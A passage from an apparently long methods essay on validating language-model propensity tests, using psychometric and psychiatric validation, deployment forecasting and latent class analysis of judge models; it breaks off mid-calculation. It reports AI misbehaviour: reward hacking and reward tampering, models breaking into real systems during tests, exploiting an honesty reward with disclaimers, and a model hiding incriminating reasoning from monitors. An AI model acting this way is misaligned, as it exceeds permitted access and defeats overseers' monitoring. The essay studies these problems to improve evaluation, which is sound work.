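| Internal activations | A classifier's reading of the model's internal numerical states | The labels that trained the classifier |
| A different judge model | A second score for the same transcripts | The transcripts, and errors common to judge models |
| A different author of the items | Responses to new prompts in the same format | The format and the judge |

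Changing the judge or the author replaces only one part of a method. Activations look like the most independent source on the list, but a classifier trained on them can reproduce a judge model's errors if that judge labelled the training examples.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models that treats paraphrases, personas and translations of a prompt as methods. But two paraphrases are so similar that agreement between them is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. The framework also uses each method to measure only one trait. Paraphrasing, for example, measures only instability. This leaves no correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which a tester needs to detect a method effect.

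Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a response habit can be a method effect for one tester and a trait for another, depending on what each wants to measure. A tendency to agree with any statement distorts the results of a questionnaire about power-seeking, but it is close to the trait that a questionnaire about sycophancy is meant to measure. *Machine individuality* (2026) shows one way to measure such habits. It divides the variation in models' ratings of words into four parts: what the models have in common, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's reactions to particular words, and a remainder. The reactions to particular words account for 16.9% of the variation on average.

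### Two benchmarks from one model

Developers can now have a language model write a benchmark and score the answers. Suppose one model writes and scores two sycophancy benchmarks, one made of essays and the other of arguments. Both sets of prompts reflect the same conception of sycophancy, and the same scoring errors affect both sets of results, so the benchmarks are not fully separate methods.

In the worked example, this amounts to raising the correlation between the methods from 0 to, say, 0.9. The correlation for the same trait across the two benchmarks then rises from 0.36 to 0.68. This is barely below the reliability of 0.72, so the second benchmark does little more than repeat the first, even though the result would look like excellent convergent evidence. The correlation for different traits across the benchmarks also rises, from 0.07 to 0.40, but a tester who measured only sycophancy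 would not see this.

Campbell and Fiske found the human equivalent in a study by Borgatta. The same observers watched 125 people in a group discussion and in role play, and rated how popular each person was and how much they liked others. In the discussion, the two ratings correlated at 0.84. Popularity in the discussion correlated at 0.66 with popularity in role play, but also at 0.66 with liking others in role play. Changing the situation did little to separate the traits when the same observers rated both. When the scores came from separate tasks, in which participants named their friends and guessed whom others would choose, the two traits correlated at only 0.47.

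### An early application: personality questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues applied the matrix to 18 language models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). They measured the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) with two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items.

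A single model has only one personality score per questionnaire, so the researchers created variation by prompting each model with every combination of 50 short biographies (like "I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer scale. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model, and they correlated scores on the two questionnaires across these respondents.

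In GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. On average, these correlations were higher than those between different traits by 0.48 in GPT-4o and 0.51 in the Flan-PaLM model, above the researchers' threshold of 0.40. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had a high average correlation for the same trait (0.84), but the difference was only 0.28. Llama 2 models without instruction training (the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) had correlations of about zero.

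The differences of 0.48 and 0.51 are evidence that the answers reflect more than a general habit of agreeing, which would raise all the correlations together. But both questionnaires ask for ratings of self-descriptions on a five-point scale, so they are close to one method. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, people's scores on a personality inventory correlated at an average of 0.52 with their self-ratings, but at only 0.33 with their peers' ratings of them. The 11 further tests that Serapio-García and colleagues used as outside criteria, on subjects such as aggression and creativity, were also questionnaires.

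The 0.90 correlation is also across personas within one model. It shows that when a prompt makes GPT-4o's answers to one questionnaire more extraverted, the same prompt also makes its answers to the other more extraverted. A model that understands the word "talkative" should show this pattern. Testing whether one model is more extraverted than another requires correlations across models.

### Self-report and behaviour in 25 models

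*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) made that comparison with clearly different methods. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality inventories, so a poor match with behaviour might only have meant that human traits describe language models badly. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about language model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis of the 240 direct self-rating items produced five factors, measured by 100 items. All five scales were highly reliable, at 0.93 or above.

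For the behavioural side, the models answered 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, which gave 2,500 responses. Three judge models rated all of them, though none rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | A high scorer | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with judge models | Human ratings with judge models |
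| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

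People and judge models largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. Human ratings were most reliable for this trait, so people could see stable differences in caution between models. Yet the models that described themselves as cautious were not the ones people found cautious. Only verbosity showed a fair match between self-descriptions and human ratings, and even there the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70.

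With 25 models, the results for single factors are imprecise, and a moderate correlation is still possible for most of them. The average of 0.09 is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18. Contreras averaged behaviour over many prompts and had raters score the same traits as the questionnaire, so the fairer human comparison is with correlations between self-ratings and ratings by people who know the person. Among the clinical psychology students, those correlations were much higher for the best traits. Correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviours, which rarely exceed about 0.20 in people, are a less suitable comparison.

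In the responsiveness row, self-report correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's, so a developer who checked the questionnaire against judge models alone would have thought it worked. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the match between self-report and the judge models. Language models may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like, and apply it both when they describe themselves and when they judge others. Contreras only suggests this, because the difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons.

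### What a gap discredits

When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske consider three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or the trait is not a single thing. The evidence on language models casts the most doubt on the questionnaires.

Contreras also wrote items that each described a scenario and offered four responses. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the direct self-ratings (average correlation −0.07), even though both formats were meant to measure the same dimensions. Models' self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words they wrote, while human ratings of their verbosity correlated with it at 0.44.

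The gap between self-reports and behaviour seems to persist even when both measures cover the same content. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios and tested 25 models on four traits. Self-reports still often failed to predict how the models ranked in behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found similar results for human personality traits. In small and medium-sized models, self-reports matched behaviour at a rate close to chance.

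A questionnaire that fails to measure one trait may measure another. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves coherently as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. The questionnaire might then be a good measure of how a model presents itself, which matters if users ask the model about itself, but a poor predictor of what it will do.

Ma, Gong and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *Beyond BFI*. They built an inventory that infers personality indirectly, and report correlations above 0.85 between its scores and what models write. If this holds up, the problem is asking models to describe themselves, not using short, inexpensive tests. But a correlation that high requires both measures to have very little random error and almost no method variance of their own. Shared content or scoring would make it easier to reach, so the strength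 of this evidence depends on how independent the inventory and the writing task were.

The behavioural test could also be at fault. The 20 prompts in the 25-model study may have been unrepresentative, which could explain the gap even if people and judge models agreed about the answers. Random error in the human ratings does not explain it. Their reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, which lowers any correlation with them, but correcting for this error still left four of the five correlations between −0.18 and 0.26.

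The third explanation, that the trait is not a single thing, is harder to assess. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in a specific task and then gave them the task. Within each model, they varied the settings and prompt wording, and correlated stated intentions or attitudes with behaviour. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.67 for honesty and 0.47 for sycophancy. Big Five questionnaires predicted nothing under the same conditions. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation held for honesty but fell sharply for sycophancy.

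The likely reason is that, in a shared conversation, the model's questionnaire answers remain in its context and influence its later behaviour. If so, the correlation is not evidence that both measures reflect a lasting trait. Sycophantic behaviour also failed to reproduce from one conversation to another, which is consistent with it depending mostly on the immediate context. But this is weak evidence against stable differences between models, because a model that was equally sycophantic under all the settings would show no variation to correlate, however much it differed from other models.

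The gap between a model's stated values and its actions is sometimes badly defined. Chen, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, point out that a model that values both privacy and helping others will contradict one of these values whether or not it agrees to share data for public health. Any single measure of the gap therefore depends on which value the tester compares the action with. A model that claims to value both honesty and kindness could likewise praise a weak essay, which would be inconsistent with honesty but not with kindness.

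Chen and colleagues instead estimate how each value relates to willingness to share data over 100 runs per model. In GPT-4o, the relations mostly had the directions found in people, with privacy concern lowering willingness and concern for others raising it, but in Qwen3-14B they mostly did not. The statistical model could not be estimated for two of the ten models, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers that hardly varied or that varied together. However, the "actions" in this study were answers to a third questionnaire, so it compares stated values with stated willingness, both measured by the same method.

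When two methods disagree, a third can help locate the fault. Suppose a questionnaire and a conversation test disagree, and the tester adds agentic tasks with new items and a different judge. If the agentic tasks agree with the conversation test but not with the questionnaire, the questionnaire is the likely problem, and vice versa. If no two methods agree, either all of them are bad or there is no single trait to find.

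## Look for evidence outside the tests, as psychiatry does

Questionnaires, conversations and agentic tasks all record what a model does in situations that a tester set up. Psychiatrists have a similar difficulty, because they make most diagnoses from symptoms that patients report or clinicians observe, with no laboratory test to confirm them. They therefore look for validators, which are facts outside the symptoms that support a diagnosis, such as illness in the patient's family or how the patient fares years later. According to *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021), a valid diagnosis provides information that the clinician did not already have. A sycophancy score should likewise provide information about a model beyond its answers to the test.

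### How psychiatrists support a diagnosis

In the 1950s, psychoanalysts dominated American psychiatry and had little interest in diagnosis. Washington University in St Louis hired psychiatrists who gave it a central role, as *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* recounts. Two members of that department, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, set out five kinds of evidence in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970):

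- *Clinical description*: the symptoms, the kinds of people who have them, and what typically sets them off.
- *Laboratory studies*: X-rays, post-mortem findings and also psychological tests.
- *Delimitation from other disorders*: rules that exclude patients whose symptoms have another explanation.
- *Follow-up studies*: whether patients keep the diagnosis and have similar outcomes.
- *Family studies*: whether close relatives have the disorder more often than other people do.

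Robins and Guze used the example of schizophrenia, where some patients recovered and others did badly. They argued from follow-up and family studies that clinicians could separate the two groups, and concluded that the patients with a good prognosis had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia. The third edition of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-III (1980), adopted a version of this distinction.

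Such studies are convincing only if the people who collect the outcomes do not know the original diagnosis. In *A Follow-up and Family Study of Schizophrenia*, Guze, Cloninger and colleagues (1983) started with 500 clinic patients and conducted both the follow-up and the study of relatives blind. Most patients who met their criteria for schizophrenia still had the diagnosis many years later.

Kenneth Kendler (1980) sorted validators by time. Antecedent validators, such as family history and earlier personality, come before the illness. Concurrent validators, such as psychological tests, come at the same time as the diagnosis. Predictive validators, such as relapse, recovery and response to treatment, come afterwards. Predictive validators have an advantage because they cannot have influenced the diagnosis, whereas a psychiatrist who knows that a patient's mother had schizophrenia may be more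 inclined to diagnose it.

Psychiatrists usually checked other methods against a clinical interview. *Case Identification in Psychiatric Epidemiology* calls the interview the "ultimate criterion" but asks whether it is itself a source of error. In 1983 Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, proposed instead that experts observe a patient over time, use all the available data, including relatives' accounts and the results of treatment, and agree on a diagnosis. He called this the LEAD standard (longitudinal, expert, all data). It uses more information than a single interview, but the experts may share a mistaken idea of the disorder. They should not see the result of the test they are helping to check.

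### When validators disagree

Kendler pointed out in 1990 that follow-up studies and family studies can favour different definitions of the same disorder. A definition of schizophrenia that requires six months of illness predicts poor outcomes well, partly because it leaves out people who recover quickly. But relatives of people with schizophrenia also have higher rates of milder conditions, such as schizotypal personality disorder, so a family study may favour a broader definition. Which kind of study should count for more depends on what the diagnosis is for, and Kendler argued that data alone cannot settle the question.

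Rival definitions of sycophancy could also each do best on a different validator. Suppose a narrow scoring rule counts only cases where a model abandons a fact, while a broad one also counts inflated praise. The broad rule might correlate better with how much a developer trained its models on users' ratings, and the narrow rule might better predict mistakes in students' homework. A developer looking for a fault in its training should then use the broad rule, and a tutoring company should use the narrow one. To find out whether the better rule depends on the validator, a tester can apply both rules to the same transcripts. *An empirical study of five sets of diagnostic criteria for delusional disorder* (2019) applied all five sets to the same 286 patients and compared them on risk factors, earlier personality and social functioning, among other things.

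Genetics has made the disagreements harder to ignore. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic variants raise the risk of two disorders. *Genetic Relationship Between Five Psychiatric Disorders Estimated from Genome-Wide SNPs* (Cross-Disorder Group of the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium, 2013) used common variants to estimate correlations of 0.68 between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, 0.43 between schizophrenia and major depression, and 0.47 between bipolar disorder and major depression. The manuals treat these as separate disorders, and their courses differ, but they share much of their inherited risk.

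In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) had already objected that Robins, Guze and Kendler assumed disorders to be discrete. A disorder that runs in families might be a separate illness, but it might equally be the far end of a continuous range. Kendell and Jablensky would call a diagnosis based on symptoms valid only if few people had symptoms between those of that disorder and those of similar ones. They add that most attempts to find such gaps had failed, but that researchers had rarely run suitable studies.

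Psychiatrists disagree about what to do with diagnostic categories. Kendell and Jablensky keep them as working tools, because a diagnosis can predict outcome and treatment response even if it doesn't mark a natural boundary. Others replace categories with graded dimensions, some with a general factor of psychopathology at the top. Network theorists doubt that symptoms need a common cause. The US National Institute of Mental Health's Research Domain Criteria instead start from biology and behaviour, such as how the brain responds to threat. DSM-5-TR, published in 2022, still consists mainly of categories.

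People who test language models can avoid part of this dispute, because a propensity score is already a matter of degree. But the dispute comes up again when a company sets a cut-off for release, such as a score below 20% on a sycophancy test. A model that scores 19% is not a different kind of model from one that scores 21%, so the company has to justify the cut-off by showing that it is useful.

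### Validators for language models

Each of the main psychiatric validators has a rough equivalent for language models:

| Psychiatry | Language models | Prediction for a sycophancy test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family history | Training history and related models | Models trained on ratings from people who like agreement score higher, and models with the same parent score alike |
| Course of illness | Persistence through further training | Models keep their order after training on unrelated tasks |
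| Response to treatment | Response to corrective training | Training a model not to drop correct answers also reduces its flattery of essays |
| Outcome | Behaviour in deployment | High scorers flatter real users more |

Training history can affect how a model behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks where cheating could earn rewards. In later simulations, the model attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own reward function. It did not misbehave to the same degree before that training. Anyone who had read the training record could have predicted that the model would behave worse afterward.

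Similarity between related models is weaker evidence. Models with the same parent also share a writing style, knowledge and refusal habits, any of which could give them similar scores. Psychiatric researchers have studied adopted children to separate heredity from upbringing. A tester could compare models with the same parent but different later training, and models with different parents but the same later training. Usually only developers have the records and intermediate versions this requires.

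A tester who wants to observe the course of a model's propensity has to train the model further, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. For example, if model B tests as more sycophantic than model A, the tester could train both on programming for a month. If B is still more sycophantic afterward, the difference is more likely to be lasting. If the difference disappears, the test may have measured a shallow habit. This check is easy to omit. When Anthropic had its model Claude develop methods for correcting alignment failures, it did not test whether the gains persisted after extensive training on other tasks.

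A model's response to corrective training is useful evidence mainly when the tester measures it on something the training did not target. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation held out from training. But training can raise a score without changing the trait. While training Mythos Preview, another Claude model, Anthropic noticed that the model was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. A test that counted disclaimers as honesty would have recorded this as a large improvement.

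Psychiatrists also treat response to treatment with some caution as a validator. The same drugs help many people with depression and many with anxiety, so a good response does little to distinguish the two. Likewise, if training against flattery makes a model terser and less polite as well as less sycophantic, a lower score on a sycophancy test doesn't show which of these changes the test measures.

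### Predicting behaviour in deployment

Outcome is the validator that matters most to a company deciding whether to release a model, and OpenAI has published the most detailed attempt to measure it. Williams, Raymond and Carroll described the company's "production evaluations" in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on four GPT-5-series releases, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

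The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model labels the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as claiming to have finished a task or producing hateful content. The share of replies with each label is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same judge labels its replies to real users, and they compare the two rates.

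For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, then revised them after it but before looking at the outcomes. Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Over 60 pairs of behaviour and release, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

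This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that gets the common ones roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, which cover 20 behaviours, the simulated rates correlate at about 0.88 with the observed ones, while the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2, correlate at about 0.87. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would be more accurate than the predecessor's rates, but their test did not support this (p = 0.66).

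Simulation was more useful when behaviour changed, which is when a developer most needs a warning. The rates of 11 behaviours changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For eight of them, the simulated estimate was closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was.

The study also provides a rare check of an ordinary propensity test against later behaviour. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test consists of prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine kinds of prohibited content, which gives 27 comparisons over three successive releases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common:

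| Comparisons | Deployment simulation | Challenging Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 | 20 correct | 16 correct |
| The 13 with a change of at least 1.5 times | 12 correct | 7 correct |

Guessing would get about half of these right, so the ordinary test was of little use for predicting changes between models. Three of its six failures in the bottom row were ties on extremism, where the test recorded no violations by any model and so could not detect a change. The test was not meant to estimate how often models misbehave, and OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 system card that the test's error rates do not represent average use. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the relevant test prompts but in only 39 of every 100,000 replies to users, a rate about 150 times lower.

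Williams and colleagues report that simulation also predicted the rates themselves better than Challenging Prompts did for six of the nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). They do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

Using real conversations removes many of the cues that produce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It labeled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional evaluations correctly.

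The main weakness for validation is that the same judge produces both the forecast and the outcome, so its errors affect both. Agreement between the two rates shows that behaviour carried over from the simulation to real use, but not that the judge's labels are right. Human readers who did not know the forecasts would provide a more independent outcome. The 20 behaviours include replies that reinforce a user's delusions, but not sycophancy.

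The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering may achieve some of that reduction, but it will not help with very rare behaviour, because OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

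The outcome itself is unstable. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions. A tester who compared a propensity score with one week of use could get a different answer the next week.

Outsiders can't repeat the study on private conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. An outside tester could use WildChat to rank models roughly, but it consists of conversations with OpenAI's models and may work less well for other companies' models.

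### Incidents as outcomes

Incidents disclosed between July and September 2026 provide a more severe outcome to check tests against. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that capability tests had led experts to expect that models could do this. Those tests don't show whether models would choose to do it, as these did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 had mentioned low absolute rates of actions that users had not asked for, which was a relevant sign but did not predict the break-in.

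Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and says that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It then built new tests based on the incidents. In one test, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the incident that worried Anthropic most, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This ranking is consistent with the incidents, but Anthropic already knew what Mythos 5 had done when it built the test. Nobody appears to have published a correlation between pre-release propensity scores and these incidents across models, and there are too few incidents to estimate one well.

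The record of incidents is also incomplete. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found another from January. The company also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, which included rerunning the models with altered evidence, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Spitzer wanted experts to use longitudinal data to correct first impressions like this one.

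### Where the analogy fails

Developers correct models that show bad behaviour before releasing them, which is much like a clinic discarding the patients who score badly on its questionnaire and following up only the rest. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating, then changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn the behaviour again. This was sensible, but it means that the models the public sees have already been selected on the measures that a validator is supposed to check.

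Correlations weaken when developers release only the versions that score well. Suppose that, across all the versions a developer trains, sycophancy scores correlate at 0.6 with flattery in use, and both follow a bell curve. If the developer releases only the lowest-scoring fifth, the correlation among the released versions falls to about 0.33. The released versions average 1.4 standard deviations below the overall mean on the test but only 0.84 below it in use, so the test makes them look better than they are. An analyst can correct for this selection if the developer discloses how widely the unreleased versions varied.

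Such formulas don't help if the developer trains models directly against the test, because the training may change how the score relates to the trait. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that if future models showed much less bad behaviour, this could be a reason for more concern, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

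OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned, and several other tests support this. But it also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour being harder to detect. A validator that doesn't depend on the written reasoning, such as damage to files or complaints from users, would help to separate the two explanations.

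Developers also replace models too quickly for a long follow-up. Guze and colleagues could trace patients over many years, whereas OpenAI's study has only four weeks of data on GPT-5.1 before GPT-5.2 replaced it. A short follow-up matters less than it would in psychiatry, because a popular model has millions of conversations a month and testers can give exact copies of it different further training. But once a model is retired, testers can copy and train it only if the developer keeps it and lets them use it.

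## Estimate accuracy from agreement among indicators

Deployment records and follow-up studies arrive late, and outside testers may never see them. But a tester usually has several imperfect indicators of the same trait from the start. If the trait is the only reason the indicators correlate, the tester can use the correlations to estimate how accurate each indicator is without knowing any correct answers. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition, which is often false when language models do the scoring.

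### Three scores

Suppose a tester gives three sycophancy tests to many AI models. The simplest factor model leaves out the method term, so each score reflects one unobserved factor plus an error unrelated to the factor and to the other tests' errors. A test's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor.

Under this model, two tests correlate only because both depend on the factor, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the three loadings:

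r12 = *a* × *b*, r13 = *a* × *c*, r23 = *b* × *c*

Multiplying r12 by r13 and dividing by r23 cancels *b* and *c*, which leaves *a* squared. The loading of test 1 is therefore:

*a* = √(r12 × r13 / r23)

If tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.42, tests 1 and 3 at 0.35, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.30, the loading of test 1 is √(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = √0.49 = 0.70. The same method gives 0.60 for test 2 and 0.50 for test 3.

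Now suppose that tests 1 and 2 use the same judge model, and that the judge's errors add 0.20 to their correlation, raising r12 to 0.62. The formula then gives loadings of 0.85, 0.73 and 0.41. It overestimates the accuracy of the two tests that share a judge and underestimates that of the third. A tester who kept the two tests with the highest loadings would discard the only one with its own judge.

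The mistake can't be detected from these correlations. Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so the wrong loadings reproduce the contaminated correlations exactly. Only gross contamination would be detectable. For example, if the shared judge had raised r12 to 0.90, the estimated loading of test 1 would have been 1.02, which is impossible.

### A fourth score as a check

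Let the tester add a fourth test with a loading of 0.40 and errors of its own. It should correlate with the other three at 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20. There are now six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail. The easiest way to check it is to multiply the correlations in pairs that use each test once:

| Product | Independent errors | Shared judge on tests 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
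| r12 × r34 | 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.084 | 0.62 × 0.20 = 0.124 |
| r13 × r24 | 0.35 × 0.24 = 0.084 | 0.084 |
| r14 × r23 | 0.28 × 0.30 = 0.084 | 0.084 |

Each product contains all four loadings, so the products must be equal under the model. If r12 × r34 is higher than the others, something besides the loadings is raising either r12 or r34. The tester can't tell which from the products alone, but knows that tests 1 and 2 share a judge and can leave r12 out. The loading of test 1 is then √(r13 × r14 / r34) = √(0.35 × 0.28 / 0.20), which is 0.70 again.

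This check needs many models. With 100 models, the difference between two of these products has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. It would take about 500 models for the gap to reach two standard errors. With a few dozen models, the check can detect little besides severe contamination.

The check also cannot show which trait the tests measure, however many models are tested. If all four tests measured politeness instead of sycophancy, with the same loadings, every product would still be 0.084. The products would also stay equal if sycophancy and politeness both raised all four scores in the same proportions. Passing the check means that a single factor is enough to explain the correlations. The tester needs evidence from outside these four tests to find out whether that factor is sycophancy or something else, such as general ability.

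### Yes-or-no labels

Judge models often give labels instead of continuous scores. Each case is then a single transcript, and a tester can have thousands of them. The tester wants to estimate how often each judge labels transcripts correctly. A judge's sensitivity is the share of sycophantic transcripts it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-sycophantic transcripts it doesn't flag. Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that are sycophantic.

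Latent class analysis estimates the prevalence of sycophancy and each judge's error rates without knowing which transcripts are sycophantic. It assumes that each transcript belongs to one of two unobserved classes, and finds the values that best reproduce how often each combination of labels occurs. The basic version also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among transcripts of the same class, one judge's mistake doesn't change the probability that another judge makes a mistake.

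Medical statisticians took up the method because they often had to compare a new test with an old one that also made errors. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that treating the old test as perfect makes the new one look worse than it is. Computer diagnosis, for example, looked bad partly because researchers counted every disagreement with a physician as the computer's error.

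Two yes-or-no tests have four possible combinations of results. Their proportions must add up to 1, so only three are free to vary, and three numbers can't determine five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence). Hui and Walter solve this by giving both tests to two groups with different prevalences. If the tests have the same error rates in both groups, there are six free proportions and six unknowns.

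Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method put prevalence at 2.7% and 71.7%, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the cultures only checked missed cases, not false alarms. Two skin tests are also a less obvious choice of tests with unrelated errors than Hui and Walter's own example, an X-ray and a blood test.

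A tester could treat transcripts from two language models as the two groups, but a judge may make more mistakes on one model's transcripts than on the other's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so a tester can't generally assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another.

With three tests, a single group is enough to estimate accuracy, because the eight possible combinations of results give seven free proportions for seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a procedure for finding the best-fitting values when several observers fill in a patient's record. It starts with a guess about each case, such as the majority view. It calculates how often each observer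 would be wrong if the guesses were right, then revises the guesses, giving more weight to accurate observers. It repeats this until the numbers stop changing.

The model fits the data equally well if the two classes are swapped, which makes every accurate observer inaccurate. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume that the observers are better than chance.

### The case for it in psychiatry

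In *Measuring diagnostic accuracy in the absence of a "gold standard"* (1994), Faraone and Tsuang urged psychiatrists to use these methods. Psychiatrists usually reported how often two clinicians agreed, which is not enough to estimate how often either was right. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity would also show how often clinicians miss a disorder and how often they diagnose one that is absent. Faraone and Tsuang warned of pitfalls and wanted the estimates to supplement validators such as family history and outcome, not replace them.

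*Clinical and Methodological Factors Related to Reliability of the Best-Estimate Diagnostic Procedure* (1997) estimated the accuracy of psychiatric diagnoses from their agreement with one another. The study used three diagnoses for each of 134 people from families with high rates of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Two came from psychiatrists who worked separately and did not know the relatives' diagnoses, and the third came from a field team that did know them. The study left out a panel's diagnosis because the panel included the two psychiatrists. Specificity was 0.89 or higher throughout, so the main problem was missed cases.

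Leaving out the panel removed an obvious dependence, but the diagnosticians still all relied on the same interview and records, so they could all miss a symptom that the patient had hidden from the interviewer. Three judge models reading the same transcript could likewise all miss something it leaves out.

### Three positives

Suppose that 20% of 10,000 transcripts are sycophantic, and that three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. If their errors are independent, the expected results are:

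| Judges that flag the transcript | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Chance that it is sycophantic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1,024 | 8 | 99% |
| 2 | 768 | 216 | 78% |
| 1 | 192 | 1,944 | 9% |
| 0 | 16 | 5,832 | 0.3% |

The tester sees only the totals in each row and which judges flagged what. That is enough to recover the accuracies. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out formulas for the three-test case, and the main ingredient has the same form as r12 × r13 / r23, with covariances (correlations before rescaling) in place of correlations. In this example, each judge flags 24% of transcripts and each pair of judges has a covariance of 0.0784, so the ingredient is also 0.0784, with a square root of 0.28. The estimates are:

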